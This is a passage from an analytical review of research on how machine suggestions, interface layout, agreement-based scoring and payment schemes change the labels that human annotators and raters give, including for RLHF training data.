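If a sceptical labeler catches 75% of wrong suggestions and keeps 75% of right ones, they will be right 75% of the time, however often the tool errs. If a more trusting labeler catches 60% and keeps 85%, they will be right 71% of the time when four in seven suggestions are wrong, and 84% of the time when only 5% are. A project can't tell which kind of labeler it needs without knowing how often its tool errs.

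People noticed some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. In another table, the claim was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of people accepted it. Each rate comes from very few tables, but the differences are large.

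A guard with a misplaced boundary makes errors of this harder kind. If it flags every coffee answer that leaves out a burn warning, each flag looks consistent, and a labeler can object only by questioning the rule itself. The emissions experiment suggests that people are bad at this, at least when the rules are unfamiliar. It doesn't show how much the suggestions contributed to the failure, because every participant saw them. People might have misread the difficult tables without them.

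### A bare verdict or a description of the evidence

A tool can direct the labeler to evidence and leave the judgement to her, rather than suggest an answer. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a moderation task with 232 people. Each person read 28 conversations with a chatbot and decided whether the final reply was toxic. Every screen also showed a label from one group of earlier raters, millennial Asian women with college degrees. The correct answer was the majority vote of all the earlier raters.

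Guo and colleagues trained a language model to find evidence that this existing label had missed. In simplified form, training rewarded a description of the evidence according to

value = best accuracy with the label and the description − best accuracy with the label alone

A description received no credit for repeating what the label already implied. Participants saw a named pattern such as "promotes violence", a short excerpt, and a one-sentence explanation. They also judged some conversations with a different hint or none, in random order.

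| Extra hint | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Another model's bare verdict, toxic or not toxic | 48.2% |
| Patterns chosen without regard to the existing label | 48.0% |
| Descriptions of evidence the existing label had missed | 60.9% |

Only the descriptions in the last row helped. They came with an excerpt and an explanation, while the patterns in the third row did not, so the presentation may have contributed as much to the improvement as the choice of evidence. The descriptions also helped some people more than others.

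The poor result for the bare verdict is surprising if people copy what they see. In Guo and colleagues' test data, the existing label matched the majority vote 84.7% of the time, and the model that produced the verdict did slightly better. Participants who copied either one should have scored far above 50% on typical conversations. The participants may have seen unusually hard conversations, or they may have often overruled the labels. People probably have firmer opinions about toxicity than about 20 unfamiliar tags for health conversations, so the labels they see would anchor them less.

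A description can also imply a label, as when someone reads that a reply "promotes violence" and infers that it is toxic. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when such an explanation is wrong. The study asked 454 crowd workers to moderate 30 posts. Some workers saw explanations, written by either GPT-3.5 or the researchers, of the prejudice a post implied or of why it was harmless.

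On posts whose prejudice was hard to spot, the researchers' explanations raised workers' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and the machine's raised it by 2.4. The machine's explanations helped less because only 60% of them were right for these posts. For one post with a stereotype about transgender people, the machine's explanation raised the share of correct decisions by about 20 points. When the machine explained another prejudiced post as harmless, 39.8% of the workers who saw that explanation decided correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none.

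The evidence from the researchers' own explanations calls for more caution. The researchers also decided which answers were correct, so it was hard to separate agreement with their explanations from agreement with their answers. Another group of workers saw only the name of the social group a post might target. This hint added about four seconds per post without improving accuracy, and 56% of the people who saw it found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations. A highlight that gives no reason might be similarly unhelpful.

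### Layout can change labels without a suggestion

Adding a tool usually changes other parts of the screen too. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, the assisted labelers had an extra question to answer, and some participants in the emissions experiment had to type a number. Such details can change labels even when the screen shows no machine suggestion.

In *Improving labeling through social science insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) tested how screen layout affects labels by having people label 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The 1,007 participants used different versions of the screen, according to the team's slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022). They labeled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech when all three options were on one screen, 46.6% when the first question was about hate speech, and 39.3% when the first question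 was about offensive language.

The two-question versions differed in which answer led to a second question, as well as in their order. When the hate-speech question came first, "yes" finished the tweet and "no" led to another question. When the offensive-language question came first, "no" finished the tweet and "yes" led to the hate-speech question. In both versions, people seem to have chosen the quicker answer more often. They may have learned to avoid the second question, as people do in surveys. Another possible reason is that, when the offensive-language question came first, anyone who judged a politely worded hateful tweet inoffensive was never asked whether it was hate speech.

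Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, removed this shortcut by making people answer both questions for every tweet whenever the questions were on separate screens. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets in each layout.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
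| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for up to 50 tweets, then offensive language for the same tweets | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for up to 50 tweets, then hate speech for the same tweets | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The highest share of hate speech labels is a quarter larger than the lowest, although the tweets were the same. In the later experiment, swapping the order of the questions for each tweet changed the share by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier one. This is consistent with people having taken the shortcut in the earlier experiment, but the two experiments used different samples of tweets.

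Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest labels in both categories. People could tick both categories, but they may have stopped after one or focused too much on the difference between the two. Tiredness could explain the lower share of offensive language in the fourth layout, where people answered that question in the second half of the task. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

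The layouts also affected models that Kern and colleagues trained on the labels, though less strongly. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without a label, ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. Models for offensive language also scored worse than average when tested on labels from the single screen, so a developer could get a different result for the same model by testing it on labels from another layout.

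The order of the tweets may also matter. The slides on the 2022 experiment describe some evidence that people judge a tweet against what they have just read. Labelers called moderately hateful tweets hate speech 51% of the time after milder tweets, but 33% of the time after worse ones. A filter that removes the worst posts before labelers see them might therefore make the remaining posts seem more hateful and so change their labels.

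### Telling correction from copying

A labeler who follows a good suggestion may be correcting her own mistake, and the unassisted labels in these experiments surely contained some. In a preliminary test, Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers showed only low to moderate agreement on the tags, and GPT-4 may have noticed references to health education that they missed. Workers rated its suggestions between "somewhat" and "overall" helpful or accurate. The experiment therefore shows that suggestions changed the labels, but not whether they made them better or worse.

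To measure how suggestions affect accuracy, an experiment needs a reference answer that the suggestion did not influence. In the coffee example, labelers who saw the model's tags changed 12 labels, six by adding a tag and six by dropping one. The effect on accuracy depends on how many of those changes agree with the reference.

| Changes that agree with the reference | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in correct labels |
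|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 12 | 0 | +12 |
| 6 of 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 of 12 | 3 | 9 | −6 |

In every row, the model's F1 score against the labelers rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Neither that score nor agreement among the labelers shows whether the labels got better or worse.

The experiment also needs a comparison group that labels the same items without suggestions, to show what the labelers would have chosen on their own. Schroeder and colleagues had such a group but no independent reference. Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had a reference but no comparison group. Guo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues' moderation experiment had both, although in the latter the same researchers wrote some of the explanations. The comparison group should see the same layout and answer the same extra questions, so that the suggestion is the only difference. Some of the suggestions also have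 to be wrong, because a labeler who copies a perfect tool produces the same labels as one who judges perfectly.

Emissions figures have a correct answer, but for toxicity, preferences or a tag such as "Health Education & Support", the right standard for judging labels depends on the labelers' role. The majority vote in Guo and colleagues' study suits a project meant to predict what most raters think, but not one that recruited a particular group to learn that group's view.

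Collecting some blind labels could provide a reference, but a better one may already exist for the New York conversations. Community workers wrote the original list of tags and applied it to quotes from those conversations. Where they labelled the same excerpts as the crowd workers, comparing the two sets of labels could show whether GPT-4's suggestions moved the crowd workers' labels closer to what the tags were meant to capture or further from it.

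## What happens to a label when the labeler is scored on agreement?

Under agreement scoring, a project judges labelers by how often they match other labelers, a reviewer or a final verdict. A machine suggestion can anchor a labeler before she chooses. Knowing she will be scored can also change her choice, even when the screen shows only the item. Companies often call the score "accuracy", but it measures accuracy only if the verdict used for comparison is correct.

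### How projects check labels and what a low score costs

TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for people who moderate online content, describes two common checks. In an audit, a colleague or a dedicated team reviews a sample of finished decisions. With hidden test items, the team sends cases it has already decided through the normal queue and compares the new answers with the earlier ones. The tests have to look exactly like ordinary work. Other projects compare each label with the majority vote or with the system's final decision.

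Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labeled images for self-driving cars, as well as 10 industry experts and 12 people who use labeled data. The annotators' companies typically had three layers of checks. A quality analyst checked every label, a senior analyst checked a random sample, and a project manager or the client checked the work again before delivery. By then, accuracy was usually around 98%, and some companies demanded no errors.

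In these companies, rejected work came back the next morning, and correcting it did not count towards the day's target. The annotators received no pay for extra hours, so disagreeing with the analyst could mean working unpaid in their free time. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report published by Germany's development agency, GIZ, lists warnings, lost bonuses and removal as other possible penalties for missing a target. Some firms discipline a whole team for its combined results. According to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, which draws on interviews with 113 moderators and labelers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, workers also lose money when they miss targets they consider unrealistic.

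### A labeler who expects the reviewer to disagree

Suppose a labeler is 70% sure that an answer about filling a coffee cup is acceptable. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that the reviewer will reject it, because he dislikes answers without a burn warning. She earns one point if her label matches his.

| Her label | Chance that it is right | Chance that it earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.7 | 0.2 |
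| Reject | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Only the last column affects her score, so "reject" is the better choice no matter how sure she is that the answer is acceptable. She would report her real view only if honesty were worth more than 0.6 points to her. The reviewer's likely verdict might also give her reason to doubt herself, but we assume she is still 70% sure after taking this into account.

An accuracy target can make this choice more pressing. Suppose she labels 100 items a day. The answer is clear on 90 of them, and she and the reviewer both get those right. The other ten are like the coffee answer, and about seven of them really are acceptable.

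| What she does with the ten hard items | Expected match with the reviewer | Expected correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reports her own view | 92% | 97% |
| Predicts the reviewer | 98% | 93% |

If the target is 95% agreement, the labeler misses it when she answers honestly but can meet it by guessing. The project's records then show her score rising by six points, even though her labels have become four points worse.

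Hidden test items can help if someone has established the right answers independently of the reviewer. Let h be the share of her score that comes from such items, and assume she can't recognise them. The expected scores are then:

"acceptable": 0.7h + 0.2(1 − h)

"reject": 0.3h + 0.8(1 − h)

The two are equal when h is 0.6, so she scores higher by being honest only if more than 60% of her score on items like this comes from verified answers. A few hidden tests won't remove the incentive to guess on hard cases, and they won't reduce it at all if the reviewer also wrote the answers to those tests.

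### Payments that reward an unpopular but honest answer

Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes designed to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions these schemes as a possible tool for collecting human feedback on AI systems, since labelers may be inattentive or strategic. The schemes compare a labeler's answers with those of her peers, but they don't simply pay her for giving the most popular answer.

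One simple version divides the reward for a match by how often labelers usually give that answer. Suppose labelers call only 10% of similar coffee answers acceptable. A match on "acceptable" then earns 1/0.1 = 10 points, and a match on "reject" earns 1/0.9 = 1.11. A labeler who finds this answer acceptable thinks there is only a 20% chance that another labeler will accept it, but that is twice the usual rate. A labeler who finds it unacceptable puts that chance at about 9%.

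| Her own view | Expected pay for "acceptable" | Expected pay for "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.80 × 1.11 = 0.89 |
| Unacceptable | 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 | 0.91 × 1.11 = 1.01 |

Honest answers earn the most points in both rows, provided the other labelers are honest too. Economists call this an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that such schemes can have other equilibria, including ones in which everybody gives the same answer whatever they think, and that honesty typically isn't the highest-scoring one. If all the labelers in the example always answered "acceptable", they would earn 10 points per item, compared with an average of about 1.1 for honesty. The project could prevent this by recalculating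 how common each answer is from the latest labels, since a unanimous answer would then earn only 1 point.

This weakness also appears with real people. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment with a peer-prediction scheme. Participants played a repeated game in real time and coordinated their answers. Labelers working alone would find this harder, but they could still settle on an obvious answer such as "reject when in doubt".

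Risk is another problem. In the example, a labeler who honestly reports "acceptable" gets nothing four times out of five. Honesty earns her more on average, but someone who would lose her job after a few bad scores may prefer the smaller, safer payment for "reject". Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, explain that the usual guarantees apply only to average scores, and to people who value every extra point equally. They propose a scheme that also works for people who value points differently, but they prove this only for questions with two possible judgements.

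Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, compared several schemes using three million assessments that students on an online learning platform gave each other. They paid particular attention to how much scores varied, because this affects fairness and people who dislike risk. They simulated the payments, so their results can't show whether real payments would have changed the students' answers.

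### Community Notes and the reward for matching the outcome

The most detailed evidence on agreement scoring in a large working system comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In September 2022 the program introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a volunteer's rating matches the note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New volunteers need a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers can lose that right if at least three of their last five notes end up with the status "not helpful".

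Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied what happened to the ratings. They used the program's public data from June 2022 to May 2023 and ran X's published code on it to reconstruct the weekly results. The code turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and models the rating r that volunteer u gives to note n as

r = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u × g_n

Here μ is a constant, h_u is how generously the volunteer tends to rate, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term represents viewpoint and is positive when the volunteer and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. If only one side likes a note, the model attributes the high ratings to viewpoint and i_n stays low. X publishes a note when i_n reaches 0.4.

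Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the periods before and after 1 October 2022.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between shared viewpoint and rating, for 1,202 volunteers active in both periods | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note ended up as helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note ended up as helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |
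| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

After the change, the sides a volunteer and a note were on predicted the rating less well. This drop in correlation is the best evidence that individuals changed, because new volunteers can't have caused it. Volunteers who had joined before October also moved further towards the majority over the next three months than those who joined later. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people in the minority began to rate strategically, anticipating the outcome.

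The correlation would also drop if a volunteer stopped marking down accurate notes from the other side. That would be a more welcome cause, because volunteers are supposed to judge whether a note is helpful, not whether it suits their side. It's impossible to tell from ratings alone whether she became fairer or began to hide her views.

Other changes at the time make the cause harder to identify. The program expanded before the November US midterm elections, its notes became visible to all US users in October, and Elon Musk bought the company at the end of October. The study had no similar group of volunteers who were exempt from the new score.

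They did have a comparison for topics. In the 12 weeks after the change, the chance that a post's note was classed as helpful rose by about 9 percentage points more for other topics than for controversial ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1). Minority volunteers also shifted their ratings away from controversial notes, by 7.5 points relative to everyone else. Both results are consistent with people avoiding subjects on which they might disagree with the final label. However, X relaxed its definition of "helpful" at around the same time, which is why the chance rose for both kinds of topic, and the new definition may have helped uncontroversial notes more. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the topic comparison descriptive and say that it does not identify the mechanism.

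Volunteers may also avoid controversial topics because writing notes on them is hard work. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that aversion to effort threatens the program. When a claim was harder to check, volunteers were more likely to criticise the note for missing key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect or biased. Difficult claims seem to need longer answers that satisfy fewer people. This could explain why they generally attract few successful notes, but it explains a change in October 2022 only if the claims became harder or the volunteers became less willing to make an effort.

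### A model of conformity and a proposed remedy

Alimohammadi and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a volunteer who wants to be honest but dislikes being on the losing side. Her best rating is a weighted average:

a = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

The weight ρ that a rater puts on her own view is 1 if she ignores the expected outcome. Suppose her own view of a note is 0.9 and she expects the outcome to be 0.2. She reports 0.76 if ρ is 0.8, but 0.48, close to "somewhat helpful", if ρ is 0.4. The researchers assume that ρ is lower for controversial notes, or at least no higher.

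If everyone is honest, the platform's estimate of each note's helpfulness provably approaches the true value as the numbers of volunteers and notes grow. But if people conform, the estimate stays wrong for at least one note, however much data the platform collects. Conformity also makes the minority look smaller than it is, because the model places the minority's more moderate members on the majority side. The proofs can't establish how many people conform.

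Their remedy is to give volunteers influence for being predictable instead of for agreeing. The platform first fits its usual model and measures how far each volunteer's ratings fall from the model's predictions. It then fits the model again, weighting each person by 1/σ², where σ² is the average squared distance. Someone whose ratings are typically 0.1 from the prediction gets a weight of 100, and someone who is typically 0.5 away gets 4. A volunteer who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep her influence, because the model already accounts for her viewpoint.

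On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average prediction error by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. But volunteers gave these ratings while Rating Impact was in force, so a better prediction of them isn't necessarily a better estimate of what people thought. The proof that the method works also assumes honest ratings, and Alimohammadi and colleagues leave its effect on incentives as a separate question. A volunteer who always copied the expected outcome could be very predictable, and the method would weight her ratings heavily.

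### Guessing what the client wants

Volunteers on X can ignore the score if they don't want to write notes. Workers at annotation companies have less choice, and the expectations of the companies' clients affect labels long before anyone calculates a score. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two such companies, one in Buenos Aires with about 200 data workers and one in Sofia with about 60 freelancers. They conducted 24 interviews in total, including some with managers elsewhere and engineers who use labeled images.

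In a trial project for a large potential client, a team in Buenos Aires had to count the vehicles entering a petrol station and, unusually, could choose its own categories. The annotators soon worried about whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. A quality analyst described how they decided: "We try to guess what the client would value the most." They had no verdict to match and no score when they began guessing, but they wanted to win the contract.

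Elisabeth, a reviewer, remembered an earlier project in which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong. She may have been, because the client knew what the product was for. But she might have given the same account if she had simply adopted the client's view.

Most annotators did not feel that the clients' categories were imposed on them. In Sofia, a client asked for the sex, age group and ethnicity of people in photographs, with seven options for ethnicity. The annotators found this easy, and the project manager noted that nobody had asked him a question. Agreement on every face would have shown that the annotators shared the client's categories, but not that the labels described the people accurately.

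Wang and colleagues describe a more open conflict. A client rejected images of roadsides because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel. The original instructions had not mentioned this distinction. One annotator objected that the two can be impossible to tell apart in some seasons, and that the distinction made no difference behind a fence, where the car would never drive. These were reasons to think the client had drawn the boundary in the wrong place, but his managers dismissed them as laziness.

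Both studies explain how expectations reach the labeler, but neither counted how many labels changed as a result or compared the same annotators with and without audits. The companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia also specialised in hiring disadvantaged people, who may be less willing to argue with a client.

### Commercial moderators with twenty seconds per decision

Commercial moderators have to meet targets for speed as well as agreement. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India and watched some of them work over a shared screen. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), the moderators typically had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each. The researchers report in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet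 is policed* (2025) that moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate. If someone checked every decision, a moderator could make about 75 errors per shift and still meet that target.

Time pressure changed the moderators' decisions, making enforcement too loose in some cases and too strict in others. One moderator needed four steps to make a post less visible, but only two to remove a post or end a live stream. To save time, she skipped posts flagged for reduced visibility, so they stayed up unchanged until somebody else dealt with them. On some platforms, moderators removed posts that should only have been made less visible, because removal took fewer steps.

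Another moderator's supervisor told her to make sure that no words highlighted by the software remained on a profile, and she deleted them without considering the context. She may have had her own opinion about the words but no reason to act on it, even though her behaviour looks like anchoring or over-reliance on the software. If the supervisor judged her by whether any highlighted words were left, deleting them all was the safe choice.

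Chatterjee and colleagues describe such decisions as "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". Over time, the moderators reduced long guidelines to short personal lists of clear violations. These lists probably help them meet both targets, because an obvious violation is quick to recognise and an auditor is unlikely to dispute it. However, the interviews can't separate the effects of the two targets, and skipping slow procedures is mainly a response to the speed target. Sixteen interviews also can't show how common these habits are.

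### What audits catch

Despite these problems, a project without audits would have little protection against careless work, such as random clicking, which produces labels that are useless under any standard. The slides *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* summarise a comparison of ways to encourage online workers, including payments for accuracy, payments for agreement and appeals to do the right thing. Incentives worked better than motivational appeals.

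Audits also find mistakes unrelated to effort. TSPA gives the example of an office whose reviewers all make the same error because the office never received a training update. In Wang and colleagues' interviews, an annotator described software that moved the boxes drawn around objects shortly before it crashed. An automatic check missed the problem, but a quality analyst who knew about the crashes could look for it.

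Many disagreements arise because instructions can be read in more than one way. The founder of the company in Sofia told Miceli and colleagues that most problems came from people interpreting a task differently, not from laziness. For a project on damaged cars, her team held meetings to agree on where a scratch ended and how severe it was. Annotators generally welcomed clear rules, which made their work easier and faster.

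The auditor can be wrong too. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) describes human error and subjective measures as inherent in many audits. Suppose a labeler is right 97% of the time and her auditor 95% of the time, on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923

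The labeler would miss a 95% agreement target even though she is more accurate than her auditor. She could improve her score by learning to make the auditor's mistakes.

Comparing decisions with a policy also doesn't test whether the policy is right. TSPA's list of likely causes of widespread errors starts with a policy that doesn't fit its goals, and TSPA suggests user appeals as another source of evidence. Appeals mostly reveal cases where moderators were too strict, because people rarely appeal when a moderator leaves their post alone.

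### A shared rule or a guess about the reviewer

Two labelers may agree because they apply the same rule or because they predict the same reviewer. The difference hardly matters when a task only needs a consistent convention, such as whether SUVs count as cars, because a labeler who predicts the reviewer correctly has in effect learned the rule. For other tasks, it matters if the labelers are there to give an outside view, because predicting the project's reviewer doesn't provide one.

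Agreement is more likely to come from a shared rule if labelers can decide a new case from the written instructions, without knowing who will check it. Their labels should then stay the same when the reviewer changes. Suppose the reviewer who wants burn warnings leaves, and his replacement doesn't care about them. Labelers who were following a written rule about warnings will keep rejecting the coffee answer, while those who were guessing what the reviewer wanted will start to accept it once they learn what the new one likes.

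A reviewer who explains a rejection gives annotators a rule to follow, so they don't have to guess. The client who rejected the roadside images could have added the distinction between dry grass and gravel to the instructions, with a reason and some examples from different seasons. The annotators could then have applied it consistently or explained why they couldn't. Without an explanation, they could learn only what this client would reject.

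## What is known about the people who write and rate answers for language models?

The published instructions for people who train chatbots often leave hard cases open, and a labeler then has to guess what a reviewer likes. When she makes a cautious choice, the reason may be the instructions, her own opinion or fear of being flagged. Most of the detailed documents date from 2022 to 2024 and describe how a few companies organised the work at that time.

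### Where a labeler can play safe

A labeler's job can begin with writing the prompt. Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training, gives sample instructions in its *Example RLHF guidelines*. The labeler receives broad topics in her field, writes an open-ended question for the model, ranks the model's answers and explains her ranking. She can be cautious when she chooses the question. If her topic is hot drinks, she could avoid asking how to serve cocoa to small children, which may produce answers that are awkward to rank, and ask how to froth milk instead. Nobody is likely to flag the question about milk or notice that the one about children is missing.

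Annotators may also write example answers. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI project in which annotators obtained four answers to each prompt, rated them from 1 to 7 and supplied an ideal answer, either by copying one of the four or writing their own. If the company's policy called for a refusal, a perfect refusal scored 7 and an answer with prohibited content scored 1. The ideal answers became demonstrations for the model. An annotator who is unsure what the policy requires may find a refusal easier to write than a careful answer, because a refusal needs only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.

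When labelers compare answers, their ranking can depend on which criteria come first. Mercor's sample instructions put helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness. OpenAI's instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. A labeler might find a plain answer about filling a coffee cup more helpful than one with a burn warning. She should rank the plain answer first under Mercor's order, but under OpenAI's she must first decide whether leaving out the warning makes it harmful. Neither order specifies how small a risk has to be before she may ignore it.

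In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labelers avoid this trade-off by judging helpfulness and safety separately. A labeler can record that the plain coffee answer is more helpful and the other one safer, and leave the developers to weigh the two. Labelers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

More specific rules can prevent some kinds of caution. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) counted an answer as unsafe if it provided, encouraged or implicitly supported harmful action, but not if it merely contained sensitive words. An explanation of how boiling coffee burns skin would therefore be safe. The annotators coordinated closely to keep their labels consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would have applied the rule the same way independently.

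Some labelers can leave a task they dislike. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at the AI company Anthropic that included red-teaming, or trying to provoke harmful answers. The researchers warned red-teamers about upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to ordinary requests for help. This protects workers, but if the people most upset by harmful answers leave, the remaining labels will come from people who tolerate them better. Labelers also marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and the researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference. A hesitant labeler could therefore keep her judgement out of the dataset by choosing that rating, without skipping the comparison.

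### Giving up money to train a fairer AI

The instructions don't show how often labelers use these options to avoid trouble, but psychologists have tested whether people behave differently when they know an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

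Participants played as responders and received offers from other people or from an AI. The researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. These participants adjusted their choices to teach it fairness, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) reports an experiment that compared 110 people who expected to train an AI with 103 who did not. Each person received 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The training group rejected more offers of $1 to $3, but the groups did not differ significantly on offers of $4 to $6.

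The participants gave up very little money. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid each person a bonus of 5% of what they had earned in it. The average cost of rejecting a $3 offer was therefore

$3 × 0.05 × 1/24 ≈ 0.6 cents

A labeler who could lose her place in a project has much more at stake, so this experiment can't be used to predict how much she would sacrifice for a principle. Only the training group saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that their choices would train an AI, so a feeling of being watched may have contributed to the difference.

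In the 2024 research, Treiman and colleagues invited people to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to behave differently, which the researchers interpret as a habit. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants and that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool suggested that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the consequences.

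These findings suggest that a labeler who knows she is training an AI may depart from her everyday preferences even without a guard. They don't test the effect of a guard, because nobody blocked, flagged or scored the participants' choices. If such changes in behaviour become habits, her labels may also take time to recover after a project switches off a flag. Comparing labels from just before and just after the switch would then underestimate the flag's effect.

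### Intuition or deliberation

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, examined whether people deliberate when they train an AI. In three further experiments, participants again decided whether to accept offers, but some of them were training an AI responder that would receive proposals from them or from other participants in a later session.

This gave selfish participants a reason to accept low offers. By accepting $2 out of $10, they would earn $2 now and teach the AI to accept $2 later, when they could propose to keep $8. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI.

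The conclusion assumes that people who deliberate are trying to earn as much as possible. But someone who decided after careful thought that an AI should refuse unfair offers would make the same choices as someone who rejected them by reflex. The experiments are better evidence that most people weren't calculating their own gain.

A labeler might likewise prefer the coffee answer without a warning herself, but choose the one with a warning because she wants a chatbot to be careful with other people. Her label would then reflect her sincere view of how the chatbot should behave, and removing a flag would not change her choice.

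### What labelers think the system can do

Labelers may also be cautious because they doubt the system's abilities. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people judge an action partly by what they expect the trained system to do next. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better route for an excellent driver, but someone who thinks the driver might slip would prefer a longer road inland.

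Their formula has the same shape as the standard one for reward models. In simplified notation,

P(labeler prefers A to B) = σ(α × (V(A) − V(B)))

V is how well the labeler expects things to turn out after each action, given her belief about the system, and α controls how consistently she chooses the option with the higher value. Suppose the inland road is worth 0, while the cliff road is worth 10 if the car copes and −10 if it crashes. If she thinks the car will cope with probability q, the cliff road is worth

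10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

The cliff road is worth 8 at q = 0.9, so she will tend to prefer it, but it is worth −2 at q = 0.4, so she will then tend to prefer the inland road. Two labelers with the same values can therefore give opposite labels, and the cautious one is right if the car is unreliable.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated the effect of mistaken beliefs with a program that learned to cross a small grid beside a cliff. The table shows its average score for each of four combinations of belief and ability.

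| Simulated labeler's belief | Program makes no random moves | Program can move at random half the time |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no random moves | 7.92 | −8.45 |
| It can move at random half the time | 3.47 | −7.36 |

When the labeler underestimated a capable program, its score fell by more than four points. However, accurate beliefs did not always produce the best result. When the chance of a random move was 10%, the program scored 1.47 if the labeler knew this and 3.11 if she assumed there would be no random moves.

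The researchers also tested whether real people's beliefs affect their answers. Three groups chose between 15 pairs of driving videos. Beforehand, one group saw a self-driving car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Each pair showed a faster car and a more cautious one, both driving legally. People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video.

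This result comes from a study about cars, not chatbots. It covers the 138 of 259 participants who remained after attention checks and some random removals to make the groups equal. The analysis used only answers that people were extremely confident about, so the effect on typical labels could be larger or smaller.

If the finding extends to chatbots, a guard could influence labels even if labelers don't fear it. A screen full of safety warnings might lead a labeler to think that the model often gives dangerous answers, and so to trust its advice less, even about coffee. Dandekar and colleagues did not test such warnings, but they recommend telling labelers about a system's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour, which could correct beliefs that are too pessimistic or too optimistic.

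### Ratings without a settled opinion behind them

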